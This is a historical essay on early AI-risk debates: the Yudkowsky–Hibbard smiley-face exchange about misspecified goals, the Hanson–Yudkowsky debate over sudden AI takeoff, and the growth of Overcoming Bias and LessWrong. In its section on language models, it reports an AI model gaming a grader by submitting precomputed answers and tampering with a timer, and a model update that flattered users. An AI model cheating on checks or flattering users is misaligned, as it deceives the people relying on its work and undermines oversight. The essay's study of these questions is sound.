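Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal, had suggested making intelligent machines love people instead of giving them laws like Asimov's. Programmers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones. The powerful machines would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring more reward. They would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when people were unhappy. They would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

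Yudkowsky asked what would happen if programmers trained a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that used the network to measure its success could then get far more reward by filling the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces than by making anybody happy.

He thought testing would not reveal the problem. A young AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would behave well and its makers would trust it. It could start making molecular smiley faces only once it had its own nanotechnology, and by then it would be too powerful for anyone to correct.

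He supported this with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

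The tank incident probably never happened. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions that contradict one another. In one, the network had learned to tell morning shadows from afternoon ones. Marvin Minsky remembered that somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently. In the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's version, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, the photos with tanks were taken in sunny weather and the photos of empty woods were taken under clouds.

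The story most likely began at a conference in the 1960s, where someone presented a network that could find tanks in photographs. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The researchers seem to have chosen their photographs carefully enough to avoid this problem, so people who later told the story apparently reported his suggestion as fact.

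Neural networks do sometimes learn the wrong feature, so Yudkowsky's point holds without the tank story. But the story was his only example of the error, and an invented example is not evidence of how often the error happens or how hard it is to catch.

### The argument with Hibbard

On 5 June, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. He also said he had already replaced the idea in a 2004 paper, which dropped the permanent wiring and proposed two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to act, with that happiness as its reward.

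Yudkowsky replied that he had picked Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote real people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. Most others, he said, had made the mistake only in conversation or by email. He offered to add a footnote with a link to Hibbard's response. But he complained that Hibbard could answer any criticism by promising a better algorithm, and had not described one that avoided the problem.

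On the smiley faces, Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was imagining a sensible mind that would notice its instructions were silly. He argued that no such mind would exist apart from the instructions, because "the AI *is* the code". A machine that counted smiley faces as smiles would be making a mistake only by its programmers' standard, and nothing in it would apply that standard. The programmers' few frowns afterward would count for very little against a galaxy of smiley faces.

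On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say whether he thought reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or could produce intelligence but not friendliness. Hibbard thought the tank network was unintelligent, while the smiley-face machine was brilliant at everything except recognising people. He thought Yudkowsky should attack a stronger design, and described one. It would keep updating its idea of human happiness and give more weight to unhappy people than to happy ones. It would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing by changing the number of people. It would also score the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill miserable people.

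Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber, immediately objected that the machine could meet its goal by finding the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaving them switched on. Hibbard answered that he meant long-term satisfaction with life, which people recognise in those who have love, meaningful work and good conversation. Powell suggested that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. He said he would not do this himself because he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would be designed only to make them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a large part of how they express their feelings, so the machine would take it into account.

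Powell's objection would hold even if the machine understood happiness perfectly, because it might still produce happiness in a way that people would hate. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is closer to a philosophical failure than a technical one, and better face recognition would not prevent it.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. Almost any program could do this by comparing the two pictures, since a computer stores them as different strings of ones and zeros. But the machine would also have to put the pictures into different groups, and nothing in a picture determines which group it belongs to.

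He reversed the tank story to make this clearer. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, and the same labeled photographs had produced a network that detected tanks, they would have called that network stupid too. The photographs fit both ideas equally well, so a more intelligent network could not determine from them which one the researchers had in mind.

His main example was an AI that learns about smiles from 15 labelled items and later meets 18 new ones:

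| Item | Training examples | New examples | What the programmers want | Another rule that fits the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3, labelled yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12, labelled no | 8 | No | No |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | None | 5 | No | No |
| Tiny smiley faces | None | 3 | No | Yes |

Both rules get all 15 training examples right and disagree only about the smiley faces, which the AI had never seen. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort 18 new items into two groups, and the training labels rule out none of them, so any learner needs a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. Yudkowsky worried that the AI's tendency might differ from the programmers' without anyone noticing until the AI met something new. He wrote that "you cannot throw computing power at this problem". The programmers might also have labelled the first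 15 items differently after learning more, and for that case the same reasoning led to his Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

He thought Hibbard's 2004 design had the same weakness. An AI rewarded when people agreed with it might fill space with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard replied on 15 June that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another. They agree almost unanimously, for example, that a smiley face is not a human being. He argued that an AI rewarded for matching human classifications would learn to match them wherever people agreed. He accepted one correction, that he should say the machine would "classify in the same way humans do" rather than recognise things as accurately as they do. He also said that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly for ever, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He added that he would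 step in to stop anybody who tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

Afterwards he put the exchange online. In a public summary, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason", because the smiley-face machine had to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. He added that even a simple neural network could learn the difference. It could if it were trained on correctly labelled pictures of both, but Yudkowsky was worried about the cases nobody had thought to include.

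### What neither man proved

Yudkowsky showed that a machine could learn every example correctly and still have the wrong idea, but he did not show that this was likely. Most of the 262,144 rules are absurd, and a useful learner has to avoid nearly all of them to recognise a dog it hasn't seen before. Nobody knew whether a learner good enough to do that would also roughly agree with people about what counts as a smile. Yudkowsky also told Hibbard that he did not think reinforcement learning could produce intelligence at all, but he did not explain why, so Hibbard had reason to complain about being used as a warning in a chapter on superintelligence.

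Hibbard had to show that his machine would share the human consensus. He argued that people learn by reinforcement and end up agreeing, so a machine that learned by reinforcement would agree with them. But people also have similar brains, bodies and childhoods, any of which might explain the agreement. His 2004 design also counted agreement only from those the machine already classified as people, so if it once misclassified a tiny loudspeaker as a person, the loudspeaker's output could confirm the mistake.

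He was right that Yudkowsky's example sounded ridiculous. But Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of contradiction was also sound. A machine can be extremely good at achieving a goal that people find stupid, as Bostrom had argued about paperclips.

Yudkowsky kept the example and added the footnotes. When he reprinted part of the chapter as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), the philosopher Colin Allen wrote a response to go with it. Allen remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier. He thought warnings to choose the right goal and avoid technical errors were about as useful as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He also objected that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superintelligence without saying how engineers would build one, when different routes might carry different risks.

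Yudkowsky banned Richard Loosemore from SL4 two months after the exchange with Hibbard. Loosemore later took Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, arguing that a machine that could be so badly wrong about happiness would make equally bad mistakes elsewhere, and so would never become powerful. By then Hibbard was less sure of his own plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the column had mainly been about the politics of safe AI, and acknowledged a mistake in its technical idea, which he had repeated in papers in 2004 and 2008.

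### What language models have added

For years no machine understood "happiness" well enough to test either view. Language models now do. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and a current model can easily explain why Hibbard would not have wanted a galaxy full of smiley faces. Events have favoured Hibbard on this point, since more capable systems did learn to sort things much as people do, including many things their makers never labelled. Computing power helped a great deal, but the models also needed the writing, which contained far more information about what people mean than any set of labelled faces.

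Some people think this undermines the early case for worrying about AI. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that Yudkowsky's institute had expected this to be much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the institute had always worried about what an AI prefers, and that getting a concept into an AI's preferences is different from getting the AI to understand it. His 2006 emails partly support him, because he wrote that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of smile apart. But his smile example was about whether the machine would learn the right concept, and language models have made that look considerably easier than he suggested.

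AI companies have also tried something like Hibbard's 2004 design. They train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to reward another. This has made the models far more helpful, but rewarding approval can go wrong in roughly the way Yudkowsky feared. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. This failure was much less serious than Yudkowsky's example of molecular smiley faces, and OpenAI was able to reverse it.

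Some tests give more direct evidence of whether a model that knows what people want will do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported several cases of cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the answer that the grading software had already computed, submitted it, and interfered with the timer. The models cheated even though, when METR asked them about such behaviour, they recognised that it was not what the user wanted.

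METR's findings are good evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction, though the models' answers don't prove that they were thinking about the user's wishes while they cheated. Hibbard could also fairly say that the tests did not apply to his design, because nobody had trained the models to care only about people's long-term happiness.

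## The dispute over how suddenly AI would overtake people, 2006–2008

On 10 June 2006, while Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing about smiley faces, Robin Hanson sent the Extropians his comments on the same two draft chapters. He thought the chapter about biases was excellent, but in the one about AI he kept getting stuck on the idea that "a single relatively isolated AI system" could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelming power.

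Much of the danger the chapter described depended on that jump, since a machine with the wrong goal could do far less harm if it had many rivals of about the same ability. The two men had disagreed about the jump for years, and in 2008 they argued about it in public, on and off, from June to December.

### What a sudden jump would need

Yudkowsky wrote in his draft that people have never rewritten the human brain and that evolution has never redesigned mutation and selection, whereas an AI could rewrite its code from scratch. Hanson replied that the code would be only one part of whatever made an AI improve, as genes are one part of evolution and ideas are one part of human progress. He argued that some parts of any such system are easy to change and others are hard, and that Yudkowsky had not explained why an AI should be so different. Hanson also noted that Yudkowsky warned readers not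 to trust their intuitions about an AI's goals while apparently relying on his own intuitions about its speed.

Hanson's own argument was that knowledge usually builds up in many small pieces, and that growth happens in the largest group that can share them. Useful genes spread through a species by sex, so a family's own new mutations add little to what it gets from everyone else. The same is true of inventions, because people copy and trade with one another. If an AI could also copy from or trade with other AIs and people, it would just be one more participant in a growing economy.

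Hanson thought one machine could leave everybody behind only if it found a far more effective way of producing knowledge and could share that knowledge internally vastly more easily than with anyone outside. If the better method leaked out, everybody would speed up together. Easy internal sharing would not be enough on its own. People already share ideas within their own heads much more easily than with each other, yet most innovation still comes from ideas that pass between people, because one person invents so little. Hanson accepted that a machine with a large enough advantage was logically possible but saw no reason to think it likely.

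### Earlier rounds

Yudkowsky is not known to have replied to this message, but both men had addressed the question before. In 1996 Hanson had compared a self-improving AI to the world economy. People understand the basics of the economy and can improve it, but its growth does not explode, because good changes are hard to find and most help only a little. He admitted that an AI might do better if human minds turned out to be badly designed.

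Two years later Hanson asked why an isolated AI should find a long stream of easy improvements when nothing else had. Yudkowsky answered that economies and species were the wrong comparison, because a seed AI would improve itself, while people are improved by evolution. He expected it to move in sudden leaps with long halts between them, because each gain in intelligence either makes the next gain possible or doesn't. He thought the history of AI showed the same pattern, with a few big successes in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson replied that becoming an expert in AI took years of reading and practice. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the field's progress, he argued, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts.

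In July 2006, a month after Hanson's message, Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, asked Yudkowsky a related question on SL4. Baum thought that language explained most of the difference between humans and apes, because it let people pass on ways of thinking and improve them over generations. If culture already improves thought, he could not see what was special about a machine that rewrites its own code.

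Yudkowsky told him that people can't use thought or education to speed up their neurons from 200 cycles a second to 200 million, but a machine's designers can replace its hardware. He expected changes to the basic design of the mind to be at least as powerful as faster hardware. Culture, he said, gives people instructions for using a brain that no human designed, so its effect depends on the brain that receives it. Telling a person to try to disprove their own theories may make them a better thinker, but carving the same words on a rock does nothing. He also gave the example of Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers had taught some language, who had picked up parts of human culture but could not learn enough to go to college.

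This was a good reply to Baum, but it didn't answer Hanson. A person raised alone may not be much more capable than a chimpanzee, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out. The rise of humans required both brains and sharing, so it doesn't show what a clever mind could do in isolation.

### The case for a sudden takeoff

The main debate took place on Overcoming Bias, the blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. But Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

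Yudkowsky thought of history as a series of searches for good designs. Before life began, there was only chance. Then natural selection searched blindly for billions of years and produced cats and butterflies, but these did nothing to improve natural selection itself. Human brains search much faster. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution would take millions of years. People have also invented writing and science, yet they still think with much the same brains as the first farmers.

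In each case, whatever made the improvements stayed almost the same while its products got better. An AI that could redesign itself would have no such fixed part, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky thought no one could work out from the history of life or the economy how fast that could go.

One of his posts, *Surprised by Brains*, is a dialogue set just after humans have appeared. A believer says that brains and language may begin an era of intelligent design. A sceptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50% faster than evolution, in which case they would need another eight billion years to catch up, and the sun would swell up first. The dialogue is a fair warning against assuming that old trends will continue when their causes change, but it can't show that the next change will be as large as that one.

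Yudkowsky answered the objection that improvements might become exponentially harder to find by arguing that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans and had not needed exponentially more time for each step. That is evidence about the change from ape to human. But he had conceded to Baum in 2006 that evolution might have been searching among designs so poor that easy improvements were plentiful. He still expected a machine to get far beyond people before it ran out of easy improvements, but he had no comparable evidence for that.

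### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson relied on economic history, as he had that June in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. The economy usually grows at a fairly steady rate, but a few times it has switched to a much faster one. By his rough estimates, it doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 under farming, and every 15 under industry. If the pattern continued, another switch was due within a century or so, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to a month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

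Hanson also expected large changes, but unlike Yudkowsky, he expected the whole economy to speed up, with one machine unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. The first living things seem to have wiped out every rival form of life, but the gains from farming and industry were much more widely spread. Hanson thought those gains spread mainly because information leaks between competitors, who copy one another, hire one another's people and use the same standards. Competitors also need one another's goods.

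Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against the same history. If changes to the process of searching matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson found that all three sped up growth by similar amounts. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. This evidence counts against Yudkowsky's theory only if growth in population and output is a good measure of progress in design. Yudkowsky had explicitly said it wasn't, though he had no other measure to offer.

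Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team improve itself by using computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have seen so far ahead of their field, yet Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the tools also needed thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea.

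Hanson took the same view of minds. He praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson agreed that people overrated clever designs. If intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge, a small team can't get far ahead by having a better idea.

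He also doubted that anybody would program an AI before engineers achieved uploading, which means scanning a brain in detail and modelling how each type of cell behaves. He guessed that uploading would take two to six decades, and that the uploaded copies would then replace human workers as computers got cheaper. He allowed that the change could still be sudden if the last breakthrough in modelling cells came when computers were already cheap, and that whoever made it could then become enormously rich.

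Yudkowsky thought such extrapolation failed once the causes changed. Human engineers had kept computers improving at a steady rate, and he saw no reason for the rate to stay the same if the engineers thought a million times faster. Hanson did not claim that it would, but he objected that Yudkowsky used concepts he had invented himself, whereas economists had tested theirs against real cases for decades.

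Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what a machine with a lead would do with it. Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that had nanotechnology when nobody else did. If trading with people was worth 10 points to it and taking over the universe was worth 1,000, it would take over. Hanson replied that any new technology can lead to total war if people expect it to, and that such talk might help bring the war about. He asked why AI was more likely than other inventions to put one party so far ahead. Yudkowsky's example doesn't explain this, because it starts with an AI that already has technology nobody else has.

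Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. In June 2008, a reader commenting on *Optimization and the Singularity* asked Yudkowsky whether he would call Hanson lucky if AI arrived without any work on friendliness, did no serious harm, and proved Hanson right about the doubling time. Yudkowsky said no, it would mean that he himself was stupid. The two debated again at a trading firm in June 2011. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, according to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. Hanson thought the result reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

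### When self-improvement explodes

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the effect of feedback. Your total earnings rise in a straight line if you spend the interest, but exponentially if you use it to buy more bonds. He thought an AI that used its intelligence to become more intelligent would change the growth curve in a similar way.

Whether that produces an explosion depends on the returns. Let *A* be an AI's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

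d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *k* is a constant and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 1, an AI with twice the ability improves twice as fast. If *r* is 2, it improves four times as fast. If *r* is 0, being cleverer doesn't help at all. Each doubling of ability takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

| Value of *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
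|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| ½ | About 1.4 times as long as the last | About 75 years |
| 0 | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |

When *r* is 2, successive doublings take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, which adds up to 2 years, as in the runaway case that Hanson calculated in 1998. Any *r* above 1 eventually leads to such an explosion. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

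Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI improving itself should either stall or improve explosively, and that a gentle takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The table only partly supports this. Steady exponential growth does require *r* to be exactly 1, but growth also continues without exploding across the wide range of values between 0 and 1. In practice, returns might also change over time, so that an AI gets stuck for years and then finds an idea that lets it improve again, as Yudkowsky had suggested in 1998.

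In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off. For example, a program that speeds up other programs can speed itself up once, but gains nothing from doing it again. Hanson replied that this left open which AIs would take off. Nobody had measured *r* for a machine that redesigns itself, and there was no way to measure it.

The philosopher Toby Ord returned to the equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He pointed out that nobody expects real abilities to become infinite, so a curve that heads for infinity means only that something missing from the model must take effect before then. He also showed that growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every moment. This happens, for instance, if ability, *A*, improves at a rate of *A* times the logarithm of *A*.

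Ord's most useful addition was the generation time, the time an AI takes to produce its successor. If every new model takes at least three months to build and train, there can be at most four generations a year. However large each improvement is, a finite number of them can't add up to infinity. A true explosion would require the generations to keep getting shorter. Three-month generations could still transform the world very quickly, but people would have some time between them to look at what they had made.

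None of this settles Hanson's 2006 question, because *A* could equally stand for the ability of one machine or of a whole industry. An industry could improve explosively while its members kept copying one another.

### What happened afterwards

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from data, rather than hand-written programs or copies of brains. Neither man had expected neural networks to succeed first.

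Yudkowsky saw support for his side in AlphaGo Zero, a program announced in October 2017 by DeepMind, Google's AI company. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and after three days it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that a fairly simple design had made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary. Hanson answered that computers had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as solving linear equations, but these had not given their owners power over everything else. Yudkowsky has since said that events turned out further from Hanson's view than he himself had expected.

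He has a good case on the design of minds, because general learning methods did far better than typing in common sense. But language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, depend on accumulated content, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They also need huge numbers of chips and cost companies billions of dollars. In his 2013 post *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson had mocked the idea of a "small project machine in a basement", and these systems are far too large to fit in one. Needing so much capital makes a surprise less likely, though it also limits the number of competitors.

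Progress has been very fast, but it did not happen over a weekend, and anyone who followed METR's results had twenty months of warning. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months and that the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

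The shorter doubling time is what one would expect if *r* were above 1. It is not proof, because companies were also buying far more chips, and task length does not directly measure intelligence. Still, part of the feedback Good described in 1958 now exists. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Training models and obtaining chips still take time, so Ord's generation time is still far from zero.

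Hanson has come to think that AI will probably cause the next great change in growth, though not necessarily through copied brains. He expects the change to take roughly a decade, which he considers "plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal any problem with an AI's goals. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which quotes this, objects that he never says why an old trend should govern a new kind of event. The objection is fair, since his forecast is based on only three or four past cases. Hanson had already answered in 2013 that the cases were a weak guide but better than none. He added that dozens of factors had affected growth over the past few million years, but growth had sped up greatly and stayed fast only three times. He therefore thought one more factor, even the ability to redesign a mind, was unlikely to cause another such speedup alone.

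Hanson's prediction that innovations would leak has held up best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared the best public models with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download. He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The true gap is larger, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, several companies in at least two countries are close together, which is roughly what Hanson expected and very different from one machine leaving everyone behind.

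But a three-month lag is small only while progress is fairly slow. At METR's rate, three months is less than one doubling, and the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can. If AI research sped up until abilities doubled every week, three months would be thirteen doublings, and the leader would be about 8,000 times ahead.

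## From mailing lists to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2006–2012

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate about AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog that was mostly about how people fool themselves. Hanson started it in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost every day for about two years before he moved to a new site, LessWrong. The people who gathered around the two blogs are now known as the rationalist community. Unlike SL4, which had been for subscribers who already took superintelligence for granted, the blogs were for anyone who wanted to think more clearly, so they brought in many people who had never heard of Friendly AI.

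### A blog about bias

In 2003 US senators denounced Hanson's plan for a market in which traders would bet on political events. He recalled on Midas Oracle, a blog about such markets, that the publicity helped him get tenure at George Mason University in 2005, and that tenure freed him to start blogging. Around the same time, he became a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

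The institute sponsored the new blog, but according to a disclaimer, neither the institute nor the university endorsed its contents. In the opening post of Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people are biased and tend to be wrongly convinced that they have corrected for it. He suggested spending a little less effort on each subject and a little more on becoming less biased in general. Anyone could comment, but the editors chose who could post. According to Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, Hanson preferred the word "forum" to "blog" because the contributors were mainly talking to each other and didn't mind if others listened.

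An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, all named in Timelines. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney and Sandberg had argued with Hanson on the Extropians list in the 1990s. Others, such as the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Michael Huemer, came from outside that circle. The opening post mentioned neither AI nor transhumanism, but three days later a blogger announced the site under the headline *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006).

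Hanson argued that overcoming bias should be your first cause. He reasoned that when other people disagree with you, they are usually more right than you think, so you could be wrong about whatever cause you support and should try to become less biased before devoting yourself to it. An economist writing on Econlib (2007) set out this argument and rejected it, as did the economist Tyler Cowen. A reader added that he had searched the blog for a definition of "bias" and found none. The argument also has no stopping point, since a person could spend a lifetime becoming less biased and never get to the cause.

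### Why Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning

Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning to serve a cause he already had. He had failed to teach Bayes' theorem to the members of SL4, and then, by LessWrong's account, made less progress on his own research than he had hoped. He decided to teach people the skills they would need for the work, until a community could find and train new researchers without him. In March 2009, he wrote in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* that after "years of bogging down" he had thrown up his hands and turned to creating rationalists.

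In 2011 he said that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew why the more appealing choice was wrong. A donor had to know, for example, that people almost ignore numbers, as they had in the study of drowning birds. He also said that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started explaining the basics. That fits his theory, though Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits must also have helped.

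The theory relied on the assumption that people who reasoned better would come to share Yudkowsky's worry about AI. Anyone who held this assumption could easily dismiss disagreement as a failure to reason. Hanson's disagreement was harder to dismiss. He thought a sudden takeoff very unlikely, even though he knew the research on bias as well as Yudkowsky did and had started Overcoming Bias, the blog about it.

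Yudkowsky's posts became known as the Sequences because he arranged about half of them into series to be read in order. They covered evidence, probability, evolution, quantum physics and ethics, as well as AI. In *Rationality*, the 2015 book made from the posts, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see a large number of things he had done "completely wrong". Some of the psychology of that period also now looks less reliable, because other researchers repeated a number of famous experiments and could not get the same results.

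### From beetles to superintelligence

Human ancestors lived in small groups whose members knew much the same facts, so they almost never had to explain a long chain of reasoning. Yudkowsky thought this was why people still tend to explain only the last step, as the LessWrong wiki's *Rationality* summarises it. The case for worrying about AI has many steps. A listener has to accept that a clever machine need not be good, that it would resist changes to its goal, and that it might improve very fast. Someone who hears only that a machine may kill everybody will probably conclude that the speaker is mad. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing steps one post at a time.

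Another of Yudkowsky's lessons, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), was about biologists who had once expected animals to limit their own breeding when food was short, for the good of the group. Natural selection rarely produces such restraint, because animals that breed freely leave more descendants. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade artificially created conditions that could favor it, by repeatedly breeding from the groups of flour beetles that stayed smallest. By Yudkowsky's account, the adults ate eggs and larvae instead of having fewer young.

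The biologists had thought of a solution that they would have liked themselves, but natural selection does not follow human preferences. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people make the same mistake about AI. When they imagine how a machine would reach its goal, they consider only methods they find acceptable and don't notice that they have left out the rest. His argument is a good reason to distrust comforting guesses about what a superintelligence would do, but it does not show that an AI would disregard human preferences as completely as natural selection does. An AI that had learned from people might pick up some of their preferences.

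By early 2009 Yudkowsky had moved on to what a friendly superintelligence should do. In *Free to Optimize* he suggested that it might give people a world with better rules, which they could understand and use to improve their own lives, and that this might be better than a god who answers prayers. This summary comes from *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by three of the site's volunteers, PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience.

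Many readers came to Overcoming Bias for its advice rather than its discussion of AI. nameandnature (2008), who was working through the archives that October, told friends that the blog's purpose was self-help and social change.

### LessWrong and its rules

A test version of LessWrong opened on 26 February 2009, and members could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky supplied his old posts as the first material. On Overcoming Bias the editors had chosen the writers, but on LessWrong anyone could post after earning a few points of "karma" from other members, who voted posts and comments up or down. Each reply appeared under the comment it answered, so a newcomer could follow one argument without reading all the others.

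For the first two months, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and AGI. Members called these "The Topics that Must Not be Named", according to the LessWrong wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, and sometimes spoke of "The Institute that Must Not be Named". He had founded the site partly to find people for that institute, but his March post explains that he also wanted atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and others to help spread rationality. For that to work, each group had to be able to stop talking about its own cause for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever". Each cause, including his own, would then gain some supporters from among the people the other groups had taught.

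The president of an unnamed organisation had told Yudkowsky that it had little luck raising money with the message "This is the best thing you can do", whereas the X-Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for feats of technology, did very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky concluded that a claim to be the best cause needs far more proof and makes people feel worse about the causes they already give to.

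SL4 could not compete with the blogs. People had to subscribe to post there, and one writer posted an idea about AI in a comment on Overcoming Bias instead because he expected that few of his readers would bother to subscribe. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed that SL4 formally close, noting that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. The few people who replied did not agree. After his second message only spam arrived, so he unsubscribed. The discussion on LessWrong then turned to how to preserve the SL4 archive.

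### Harry Potter

The most successful recruiting tool was a work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published in chapters from February 2010 to March 2015. In this version, Harry was raised by a scientist and starts running experiments when he arrives at the school of magic. Readers who wanted to know more about his methods could read about them on LessWrong.

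Of the 1,090 people who answered the site's 2011 survey, 196 had found the site through the story, 121 through a friend and 96 through a search engine. The next year, 262 of about 1,200 had come through the story. The story also brought MIRI donors. When MIRI asked people who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named the story. Some of the story's readers later joined effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do the most good, according to the post *Read the Sequences*.

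### Who answered the surveys

Scott Alexander, one of the site's regular writers, ran a first survey in 2009, and 166 people answered it. In *2011 Survey Results*, 89% of respondents were men and 8% were women. Half were 25 or younger, 43% were students, and about a third worked in or studied computer science. Only 43 people were involved in AI. About 83% were atheists and fewer than 4% believed in God. On politics, 34% chose "liberal", 32% "libertarian" and 27% "socialist". At least 231 people had been to a local meetup, and 47 had signed up to have their bodies frozen after death.

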